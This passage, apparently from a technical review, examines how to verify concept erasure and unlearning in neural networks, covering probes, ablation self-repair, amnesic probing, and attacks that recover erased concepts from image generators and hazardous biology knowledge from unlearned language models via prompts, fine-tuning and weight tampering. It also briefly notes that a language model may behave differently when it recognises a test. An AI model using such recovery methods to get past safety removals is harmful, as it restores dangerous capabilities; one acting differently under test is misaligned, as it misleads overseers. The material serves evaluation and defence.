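This proves that a classifier can leak gender, but it does not prove that a normal one leaks as much. The inner classifiers learned to reveal gender and did not predict occupation. For 15 pairs of occupations, such as physician and nurse, classifiers trained to tell the two apart leaked much less. The paper reports this comparison only for pairs, so it does not show how much an ordinary classifier with 28 occupations would leak.

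The result also undermines earlier work's assumption that a language model's last step could not recover a linearly erased concept because that step is linear. The model computes its scores linearly, but it then applies a nonlinear function, the softmax, over tens of thousands of tokens.

### Erasing at every layer

One response to recovery is to erase the concept again before each layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. It fits the erasers in sequence:

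1. Fit LEACE on the vectors that enter the first layer.
2. Apply that eraser and pass the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser on the result, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. An eraser for a later layer, if fitted on the untouched model, would equalise averages that the earlier edits have since changed.

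Scrubbing part of speech in this way caused the rise in LLaMA-7B's prediction error mentioned earlier, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. The error rose more in larger versions of the model, from 0.66 to 1.84 with 13 billion weights and from 0.62 to 1.96 with 30 billion.

The increase in error doesn't reliably show how much a model depends on the concept, because some of the increase depends on the eraser. SAL, an earlier eraser with the same linear guarantee, raised the smallest model's error to 3.24 because it moves the vectors further than necessary.

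The paper also includes a correction to one figure from a separate experiment, a form of amnesic probing that erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The figure gave the baseline for filling in missing words as 0.892 instead of 0.928 because of a typing error. The correction does not change the scrubbing results.

Scrubbing guarantees only that the class averages are equal before each layer, in the population used for fitting. Between erasers, a layer can still use a nonlinear trace of the concept. The guarantee also covers each position separately, so attention can still combine information from two positions, and no eraser follows the final softmax. Belrose and colleagues want tests on much narrower concepts that measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Part of speech is unusually broad because every word has one, so success there is weak evidence about a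 concept such as gender.

### Components that compensate

Some methods remove a concept by disabling the parts of a model that seem to carry it, such as a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). Ablation means replacing a component's output with zeros, an average or its output on another input. Other components often compensate for the loss.

Researchers measure compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to the score of the next token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when ablating the component also changes what the later layers compute. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the later layers lose information they normally use.

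In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

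Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training method that randomly disables units, so the compensation cannot come from training the model to cope with missing units.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the correct token's score when a head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

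Part of this compensation needs no backup component. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides each vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and what remains ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

A few neurons also contribute by suppressing the correct token less than usual. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. A verifier therefore can't expect to find one backup component and disable it too.

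Neither study erased a concept, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether internal features recover as scores do. A component can restore information only if it can still read it somewhere. Self-repair therefore cannot bring back a concept that is absent from all positions of a layer taken together, but it can undo an erasure that disables a few heads and leaves other paths for the information.

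Self-repair also makes it harder to test whether the model uses the concept. If removing the concept barely changes the outputs, the model may not have been using it, or other components may have compensated for the removal.

### How hard the ablation pushes

Rushing and Nanda suspected that some apparent self-repair is a side effect of putting a model into states that no real input would produce. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for a more specific version of this idea, in which the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the untouched model. Ablation removes the signal they were opposing, so their opposition fades, and this fading looks like repair.

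They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the true-or-false answer. They measured every change to such a neuron as a dose

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the value they set, $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the statement under test. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement.

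Ordinary ablation sets the dose haphazardly. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which takes it well past the value for a false statement. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Replacing the neuron's value with its average gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can still be far from 0 for individual pairs.

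Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components responded. Between doses of −1 and 1, a component's contribution followed a straight line, $\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$, and the slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components tested. In 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning the component opposed the neuron's signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two new doses, with a median error of at most 9% of the component's range. Dormant backups that switched on only after a loss should instead have shown a flat response followed by a jump.

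A similar test used GPT-2 Small, an older language model in which earlier researchers had identified backup heads. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence against an emergency response in these settings. But the main experiment covers one task and one answer token, and the components had outputs with an obvious link to words for truth or falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work, though the two studies measured different things.

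Under either explanation, the change in output understates what the removed component was doing. A verifier can address this by applying the edit at several strengths and reporting the whole curve. This is useful for LEACE too. For a concept with two values, LEACE is a kind of mean ablation, because it sets one coordinate to its average on every input. The effective strength of the edit can therefore vary between inputs even though the class averages are exactly equal.

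### Cues that spread before the edit

An edit can also come too late in the network. *Inference Dynamics* examines how long image classifiers depend on the place where a visual cue entered the network. Wang and Lu used pictures of birds whose backgrounds are misleading cues to the species, and pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. They made a copy of each picture without the cue.

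They ran the original input and a copy without the cue through the network. One layer at a time, they replaced the original's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the run continue. If the prediction changed as much as it did when the cue was missing from the start, the cue's influence could still be removed at that location. If it hardly changed, the influence had moved elsewhere.

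In 86% to 93% of cases, the replacement stopped working at some depth and stayed ineffective over several consecutive layers, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. The median depth was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and type of model. The differences between the two runs had usually begun to spread to other locations before that point.

The timing of the replacement had a large effect on accuracy for the worst-performing group of pictures, such as water birds shown on land. The best replacement before lock-in gave an accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

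The classifiers had already processed the cue before the edit removed it from one location, so the paper's subtitle, which describes classifiers that keep using cues after removal, is easy to misread. Wang and Lu draw only the narrow conclusion that editing the original location no longer works. Replacing the activations at every location would reproduce the cue-free prediction exactly, at any layer. A language model could have the same problem if someone erased gender only at the word "she" after several attention layers had already copied it to other words.

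### Testing every later layer and position

A verifier with access to the activations can look for recovery directly:

1. Keep the eraser active and run held-out text through the model. Save the vectors at every position after each later layer, along with the final scores, probabilities and chosen answers.
2. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on each layer. Texts differ in length, so group positions by role, such as the pronoun, the occupation word and the last token.
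3. Train further probes on several positions together, to find information that no single position holds.
4. Train probes on the final probabilities, and separately on the answers alone. Score them within each task group, because an occupation already gives some information about gender.
5. Repeat all of this on the unedited model, to show how much each layer normally reveals.

Testing every layer and position after the edit creates many chances for a false alarm. If the edit comes after the sixth of BERT's twelve layers and the text has 128 tokens, there are 768 combinations of layer and position to test. With a 5% false positive rate per test, about 38 would appear to leak even if the concept were gone. The verifier should use validation data to find the combinations with the most leakage, then score only those on the test set.

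If probes recover the concept at a later layer, the next step is to extend the edit to all positions at the original layer, refit the eraser and run the probes again. If they no longer recover the concept, it probably came through positions that the first edit missed. If they still do, the erased vectors must still contain the concept, because all later computation starts from them. The model's own layers have then acted as a nonlinear probe, stronger than those the verifier used at the point of the edit.

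Likewise, if a probe can predict the concept from the model's final outputs but no probe can detect it in the last layer, the last-layer probes were too weak, because the outputs depend only on that layer.

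## Behavioural tests

A verifier can also test an erasure by examining the model's outputs. The verifier can check whether the concept still appears in them, or measure how they change after the erasure to find out whether the model had been using the concept. General damage to the model can mislead the verifier in both cases, because a broken model stops producing the concept and also gets worse at everything else.

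### Did the model use the concept?

The standard method for the second purpose is amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to erase six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the vectors that BERT uses to predict words. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted as many randomly chosen directions as INLP had removed. If deleting random directions lowers accuracy as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT used the property.

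These results are for the easier of two settings, in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. Its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
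| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for part of speech. A linear probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, where chance is 59%, but deleting this information did no harm. BERT therefore apparently doesn't use phrase boundaries, though Elazar and colleagues suggest it may use them in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm done by erasure.

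The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little to compare. In the harder setting, where BERT could not see the word, INLP found 820 directions to delete, more than the vector's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.67% with both the targeted and the random deletion, which is presumably what BERT scores by giving the same answer every time. Without the random deletion as a control, the targeted deletion would have looked like the most successful erasure of all.

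Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. This time random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of them. With the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after random deletion. One likely reason is that the random control deleted more dimensions than INLP did. For grammatical relations they counted 779 INLP directions, and deleting 779 random directions erases a 768-dimensional vector completely. INLP left accuracy at 8.7%, so some of its directions must have overlapped. The control should delete as many dimensions as INLP actually removes (the rank of the deletion), which can be fewer than the number of INLP directions.

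The result is much clearer with LEACE. Accuracy was 71.0% after LEACE erased the 45 tags, compared with 94.0% after deleting 45 random directions. The comparison is still lenient, because 45 random directions out of 768 contain little that BERT uses, and deleting almost any important direction would do more harm. A stricter control would delete directions along which the vectors vary as much as they do along the erased ones, or erase an unrelated property with the same number of labels.

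A second control tests whether the eraser removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. If only the property was missing, accuracy should recover. In the 2025 experiment, returning the grammatical relations brought accuracy to 96.6% after LEACE but only 87.1% after INLP. A full recovery should slightly exceed the original 94%, because Elazar and colleagues found that the extra labels also raised accuracy by three to four points in a model with nothing erased.

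Even when both controls succeed, the size of the drop doesn't measure how much BERT relied on a property, because the drop depends on which eraser is used, as it did in the scrubbing experiments. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried mean projection, which deletes the directions between class averages without whitening the data first. Probes predicted grammatical relations with 14.3% accuracy after either mean projection or LEACE, but word prediction fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and by 7.3 with LEACE.

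*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines two measures of an edit into one score, reliability. Completeness, $C$, is how fully the edit removes the target property, and selectivity, $S$, is how well it preserves the others. Reliability is their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is zero for an edit that does nothing or destroys everything.

### Damage that looks like removal

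Damage is just as misleading when the verifier is only checking whether the concept still appears. A wrong letter on a multiple-choice test counts as forgetting, whatever the reason for it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge and gives an example in which the models also answered open questions with malformed text. Those models had lost the ability to answer, which is not evidence that they had lost the knowledge.

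The result of a multiple-choice test also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. One method picks the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, and another picks the option whose full text is most probable. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored the original accuracy of unlearned models under the first method but not under the second.

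Comparison with a reference model makes this kind of damage visible. TOFU, a widely used benchmark from 2024, consists of questions about invented authors, so researchers can train one model on all the facts and a reference model on all except those to be forgotten. TOFU measures how strongly each model prefers true answers to false ones, and the unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference from the reference ($p>0.1$). *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, reduced Llama 3's general usefulness score to zero. The resulting model failed the comparison, with $p$ around $10^{-22}$, but might well have passed a test that only counted wrong answers.

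### Asking in another way

An unlearned model may fail only on questions that resemble those used to train it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration with a version of Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had asked it to continue passages about Harry Potter and used GPT-4 to rate how familiar it seemed with the books. It scored 77% below the original model.

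The forgetting mostly persisted when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but the original model did so poorly in those languages that the test was weak. Adding the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, brought back some knowledge. Switching to trivia questions made the largest difference. The two models scored nearly the same on questions with two options, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the first measure favoured this unlearning method because it rewarded using terms specific to the books, which the method had trained the model to avoid.

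Later studies differ on how much wording matters. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearned models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on differently phrased questions about the same claims. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), new wordings rarely recovered the forgotten facts, and scores on them moved by less than four percentage points. Since either result could hold for a new model, a verifier has to test several wordings and formats.

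The test language can matter much more than it did for Lynch and colleagues. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the same facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in English lowered its English score, initially 97, by 93 points, but its Chinese score by only 9 and its Russian score by 4. Training in each language separately may have given the model several copies of each fact, which would make the facts harder to erase.

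Lizzo and Heck found a smaller failure with translated TOFU questions. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish and Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. They conclude that the information remains accessible, but their test doesn't establish this, because a model fails whenever it differs enough from the reference. The models ruined by gradient ascent also failed. Correct answers in Hindi would be direct evidence that the information remains accessible.

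### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Verifiers can test an image generator for a concept in more ways than by changing the prompt. Models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little at each step, often over 50 steps, guided by the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. The first steers the model away from the concept when a prompt mentions it, but leaves the model able to draw it. The second destroys that ability, so the model is unlikely to produce pictures of the concept however the process starts.

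Lu and colleagues applied seven erasers to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. Besides ordinary prompts, they used tests that attack the model in different ways:

- **Optimised input.** A search adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the model draws the concept.
- **Completion.** The original model carries out the first 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model finishes the picture.
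- **Added noise.** The tester adds extra random noise after each step, so that generation can wander away from its usual path, and keeps the best of several attempts.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the success rate for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Eraser | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Completion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
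|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

The seven methods perform similarly on ordinary prompts but very differently on the other tests. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fit the first description, since the concept returns in every kind of test. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept. STEREO resists optimised inputs and noise, but it still finishes about a fifth of the pictures that the original model began. The methods that resist best also do worst on unrelated concepts, so they may seem thorough partly because they damage the model more generally.

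Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of each erasure and looked at what the model generated in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images tended to converge on one neighbouring concept, while the two ESD methods produced varied images. The researchers take this as further support for the distinction, though they note that steering can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

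Some of the recovered pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test itself supplies part of the concept. In the completion test, the original model has already set out the picture's rough composition. The optimised inputs come from textual inversion, a method designed to make generators draw things they had never seen, so it might succeed even if the concept were gone. In another test, the erased models filled in the masked centre of a picture, and the classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results. But the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part left visible. The same objection applies to a test added in the final version by Lu and colleagues, in which a classifier trained to recognise the concept guides each step. Running all these tests on a model trained without the concept would show how much of it the tests can supply.

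The noise test adds no information about the concept, but its results also need to be compared with those of an ordinary random sampler. Most samplers of this kind can run with or without randomness. For ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, ordinary random sampling alone produced the concept in 13%, 20% and 17% of images, so the added noise accounts for only part of the recovery.

### One eraser, two sets of prompts

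Ordinary prompts can also give very different results depending on who writes them. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tested four ways of preventing Stable Diffusion from generating nudity. One of them, Safe Latent Diffusion, leaves the weights unchanged and steers each picture away from unsafe content during generation. On 931 prompts from I2P, a standard benchmark whose prompts are not explicit, a detector found nudity in 14.1% of its pictures. On prompts that asked for nudity directly, the detector found it in 85.5%, almost as high as the 88.2% for the unprotected model.

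Zhu calls those last two rates statistically indistinguishable. With 1,500 pictures from each model, a direct comparison suggests a small difference, but three percentage points is too little to justify deploying the method. The 14.1% also needs a baseline, because any model will produce less nudity from prompts that don't ask for it.

The other methods change the weights and did better on explicit prompts: UCE leaked 16.4%, ESD 9.8% and RECE 1.4%. RECE also leaked 1.4% on the benchmark, but ESD leaked 1.9% there, so its rate on explicit prompts was about five times higher. Zhu's description of such methods as stable across the two sets of prompts is therefore true of RECE but not of ESD. A verifier who used only the benchmark would have underestimated ESD's leakage as well.

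These rates also depend on the detector. When Zhu scored the same pictures with a second detector, the lower confidence limit for Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 83.7% to 40.6%. The order of the methods stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Tests written by language-model agents

A fixed set of prompts covers only what its writers thought of, and developers can tune their erasers to it. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new tests. One agent proposes a testing strategy, drawing on summaries of published research. A second agent criticises the strategy for lack of novelty, detail or feasibility, and the first revises it. A third turns the strategy into code and runs it, and an image classifier or a vision-language model checks the generated images for the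 concept. The next round starts from a summary of what worked.

Over ten rounds of ten images for each of ten concepts, the system recovered the erased concept in 51.1% of images on average. The best of five existing approaches recovered it in 45.9%, and GPT-5, when simply asked to write adversarial prompts, in 12.6%. The system's largest lead was on Van Gogh's style, which it recovered in 90% of images, compared with at most 57% for the other methods. It also did better on concepts that other methods could hardly recover, such as Mickey Mouse, at 20% compared with at most 11%. But at least one older method did better on four of the ten concepts, including violence, where the older method reached 69% and the system 20%. Using the best older method for each concept would have raised the average to 55%, although finding out which was best would have taken five times as many images. The agents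 are therefore useful alongside existing tests but would not replace them well.

Stronger erasure makes failures harder for the agents to find. When Xue and colleagues extended one eraser's training from 200 to 500 epochs, the share of rounds that exposed a failure fell from 68% to 39%. Some of that drop came from problems with the agents' own code, which ran successfully in 92% of rounds at 200 epochs and 71% at 500. A report should therefore count crashed tests separately from tests the eraser passed.

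Automated search can also exaggerate leakage. The system counts a strategy as successful if the detector flags any of its ten images. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of images would make about one in ten useless strategies look successful. A verifier can estimate this error rate by running the same strategies on a model that never learned the concept.

### Matching outputs, different representations

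Suppose that a model passes every behavioural test and even gives the same outputs as a model retrained without the concept. Its representations may still contain the concept. Yong and colleagues prove this with a short construction. A classifier's last step multiplies the representation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the scores. If $W$ ignores some direction $z_0$, so that $Wz_0=0$, then

$$W(h+z_0)=Wh.$$

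If we add $z_0$ to the retrained model's representation of every aeroplane, all its outputs stay the same, but a linear probe along $z_0$ can pick out the aeroplanes.

Their experiments found something similar in trained networks. Four unlearned image classifiers almost never answered "aeroplane", but new linear layers recovered most of the aeroplanes from them. A fifth method, SCRUB, also had zero accuracy on aeroplanes, but a new layer recovered only 46%, about as many as from a retrained network. Output accuracy could not distinguish SCRUB from the other four.

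Yong and colleagues then compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. It equals 1 if their representations match apart from rotation and scale. Networks differ somewhat even when they come from the same training procedure, so the researchers retrained ten without aeroplanes. The CKA between them on aeroplane pictures ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained network fell within that range, while all seven unlearned networks fell below it.

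A low score on this measure does not mean that the concept remains. SCRUB scored 0.52, below the original network's 0.58, although its aeroplanes were about as hard to recover as those of the retrained network. POUR-P scored 0.63, close to the best of the seven, but leaked the most to the linear layer. UNSIR, which wrecked the network, scored 0.02. The comparison detects any departure from retraining, including damage, so it is more useful for flagging an unlearned model for further checks than for measuring leakage.

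### What a clean result supports

Behavioural tests measure how often people who use the model will encounter the concept, which no probe can measure. If realistic prompts produce the concept, the erasure has failed for that use, and the verifier can tell this without knowing where the information was stored. If they don't, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

Let $p$ be the probability that a response contains the concept. The chance that $N$ independent responses are all clean is $(1-p)^N$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. After 1,500 clean responses, a verifier can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%. A model with a rate just under 0.2% could still produce the concept about 2,000 times in a million requests.

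The calculation assumes that the detector misses nothing. If it catches only half the cases, the limit doubles. Zhu repaired the UCE model and then found no nudity in 1,500 new pictures, but an independent detector flagged two of them (0.13%). Those may be false alarms, and someone would have to look at them to know.

Tests need to account separately for repeated attempts. Many tests of language models record one answer per question, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, while deployed models usually choose each word at random in proportion to its probability. *Leak@$k$* (2025) points out that a user can ask the same question repeatedly. If 1% of sampled answers contain the erased fact, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, even though the most probable answer may not contain it.

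Direct sampling is impractical for very rare outputs, so Zhu pushes the generation process towards the concept, then corrects for the push to estimate how likely the concept is to appear without it. In a small artificial model, this method estimated a probability of about three in a billion for an event that never appeared in 200,000 ordinary samples. For Stable Diffusion, Zhu uses the required push only to rank erasers. Across 18 combinations of concept and eraser, those that needed more push generally leaked less, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

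These limits apply only to the kind of prompt the verifier sampled. A user of Safe Latent Diffusion would have learned almost nothing about explicit prompts from a clean result on the mild benchmark, and a language model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Someone trying to recover the concept will choose prompts that work, so an average over ordinary prompts does not bound their chance of success. Lizzo and Heck recommend that anyone who claims a model has forgotten a concept should list the routes they tested, such as paraphrases, languages and deliberate attacks, but they accept that no such list can certify deletion.

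## Recovery by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that no longer shows in a model's outputs, so it is a harder test of unlearning than prompting. But it can also teach the model the concept from scratch, so a verifier needs a way to tell recovered knowledge from new knowledge.

### Removal from the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and that someone trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the finished weights should not depend on which year was correct, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The condition is

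$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

This definition is meant for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model with basic information about the World Health Organization can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and an erasure method should not have to remove this ability.

A verifier has only one model, so they can't compute this mutual information, but they can sometimes show that it is above zero. Suppose a procedure that starts from the unlearned weights answers four-option questions with 66% accuracy, and each option was equally likely beforehand. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the weights then carry on average at least 0.54 of the 2 bits needed to specify each answer. An accuracy of 25% gives a lower bound of zero. This result would occur if the knowledge had been removed, but also if it remained and the procedure failed to recover it.

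### Training on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the model on the erased facts and measures how quickly it relearns them. But models also learn new facts quickly. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. The model typically needed about four updates on a fact it had never seen to give the right answer a 90% probability among eight candidates. If it had learned a fact and partly forgotten it, it needed about 0.7 fewer updates than if it had seen the same names and words without the fact. Most of the improvement in such a test is therefore new learning.

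Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test avoids this problem. The verifier fine-tunes the unlearned model on one part of the erased facts, $T$, and tests it on another part, $V$, that nobody could infer from $T$. Training on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold the erased facts, but it can't teach the model the answers in $V$.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods:

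- Gradient difference trains the model to make the erased text less likely and other text more likely.
- RMU disrupts the model's activations on the erased text.
- The third method trains the model on incorrect answers.

They applied these to dates of twentieth-century events, to subjects from MMLU, and to WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity with near-duplicates removed. Each dataset had five splits of 157 items, four for training and one for testing. The unlearning used plain sentences stating the facts, but the fine-tuning and the test used four-option questions. For the main results, they allowed unlearning to lower accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

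In these experiments, every unlearned model recovered at least the 88% mentioned earlier, measured against the original model after the same fine-tuning. On the historical dates, fine-tuning still recovered much of the erased knowledge even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

Two further experiments test the method itself. In the first, the researchers invented names and birth years and fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. However, they tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes through the data and kept the best result. Selecting the best result could easily account for a few points.

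In the second, they built a model that was certain to still contain the birthdays after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, to 98% accuracy, and then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on the other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

When the model had learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but dropped below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which use facts taught by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge learned in the original training.

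The birthday result also depends on clean data. An earlier version of the list gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that list fine-tuning did recover the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer's question, and fixing it removed most of the recovery after those two methods.

The method has two limits that more data would not remove. If an eraser hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not expose the others. The method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into independent parts.

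### A recovery rate that counts guessing

The recovery rate that Deeb and Roger use is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's, both measured on $V$ after fine-tuning. On four-option questions this ratio never falls to zero, because a model with no knowledge still gets about a quarter of them right. If the original scores 75% and the unlearned model 25%, the recovery rate is 33% even though nothing has come back. Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both scores fixes this:

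$$R=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-c}{A_{\text{original}}-c}.$$

The correction doesn't overturn their main result. If the original model scores 75%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 66%, and the corrected rate is 82%. The correction matters much more when an eraser nearly succeeds. The rates below 35% for the birthdays could mean almost no recovery if the original model scored close to 100%, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2%.

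The correction also changes how well newer methods appear to work. Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The table shows their results for cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. The last two columns use that score as the denominator, so they are only roughly comparable with the 88%.

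| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Uncorrected recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 88% | 78% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65% | 37% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 55% | 20% |

MLP breaking pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions. CIR and MCU, explained below, both try to keep the unlearning out of directions that many inputs share. Without the correction, the best method seems to leave more than half of the knowledge recoverable. With it, about a fifth is recoverable, and only 4% on the biosecurity questions. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

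Xiao and colleagues also report how many points each model gains from fine-tuning. Adding MCU to the third method in the table cuts this gain from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that reduction comes from a higher score before fine-tuning (25.9% against 20.2%). The 20.2% score is below chance, which probably means that the model is avoiding the correct answer, and ending that alone would add several points. Comparisons of relearning are more reliable when the models start from about the same accuracy, and accuracy after fine-tuning is a better measure than the gain.

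### How little training it takes

The largest comparison of recovery methods is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology. They tested 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints for each method and one published model. They attacked each model with five methods that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The table shows the best checkpoint for some of the unlearning methods. The first three columns are accuracy on the biology questions, and the last is a conversation score out of ten.

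| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

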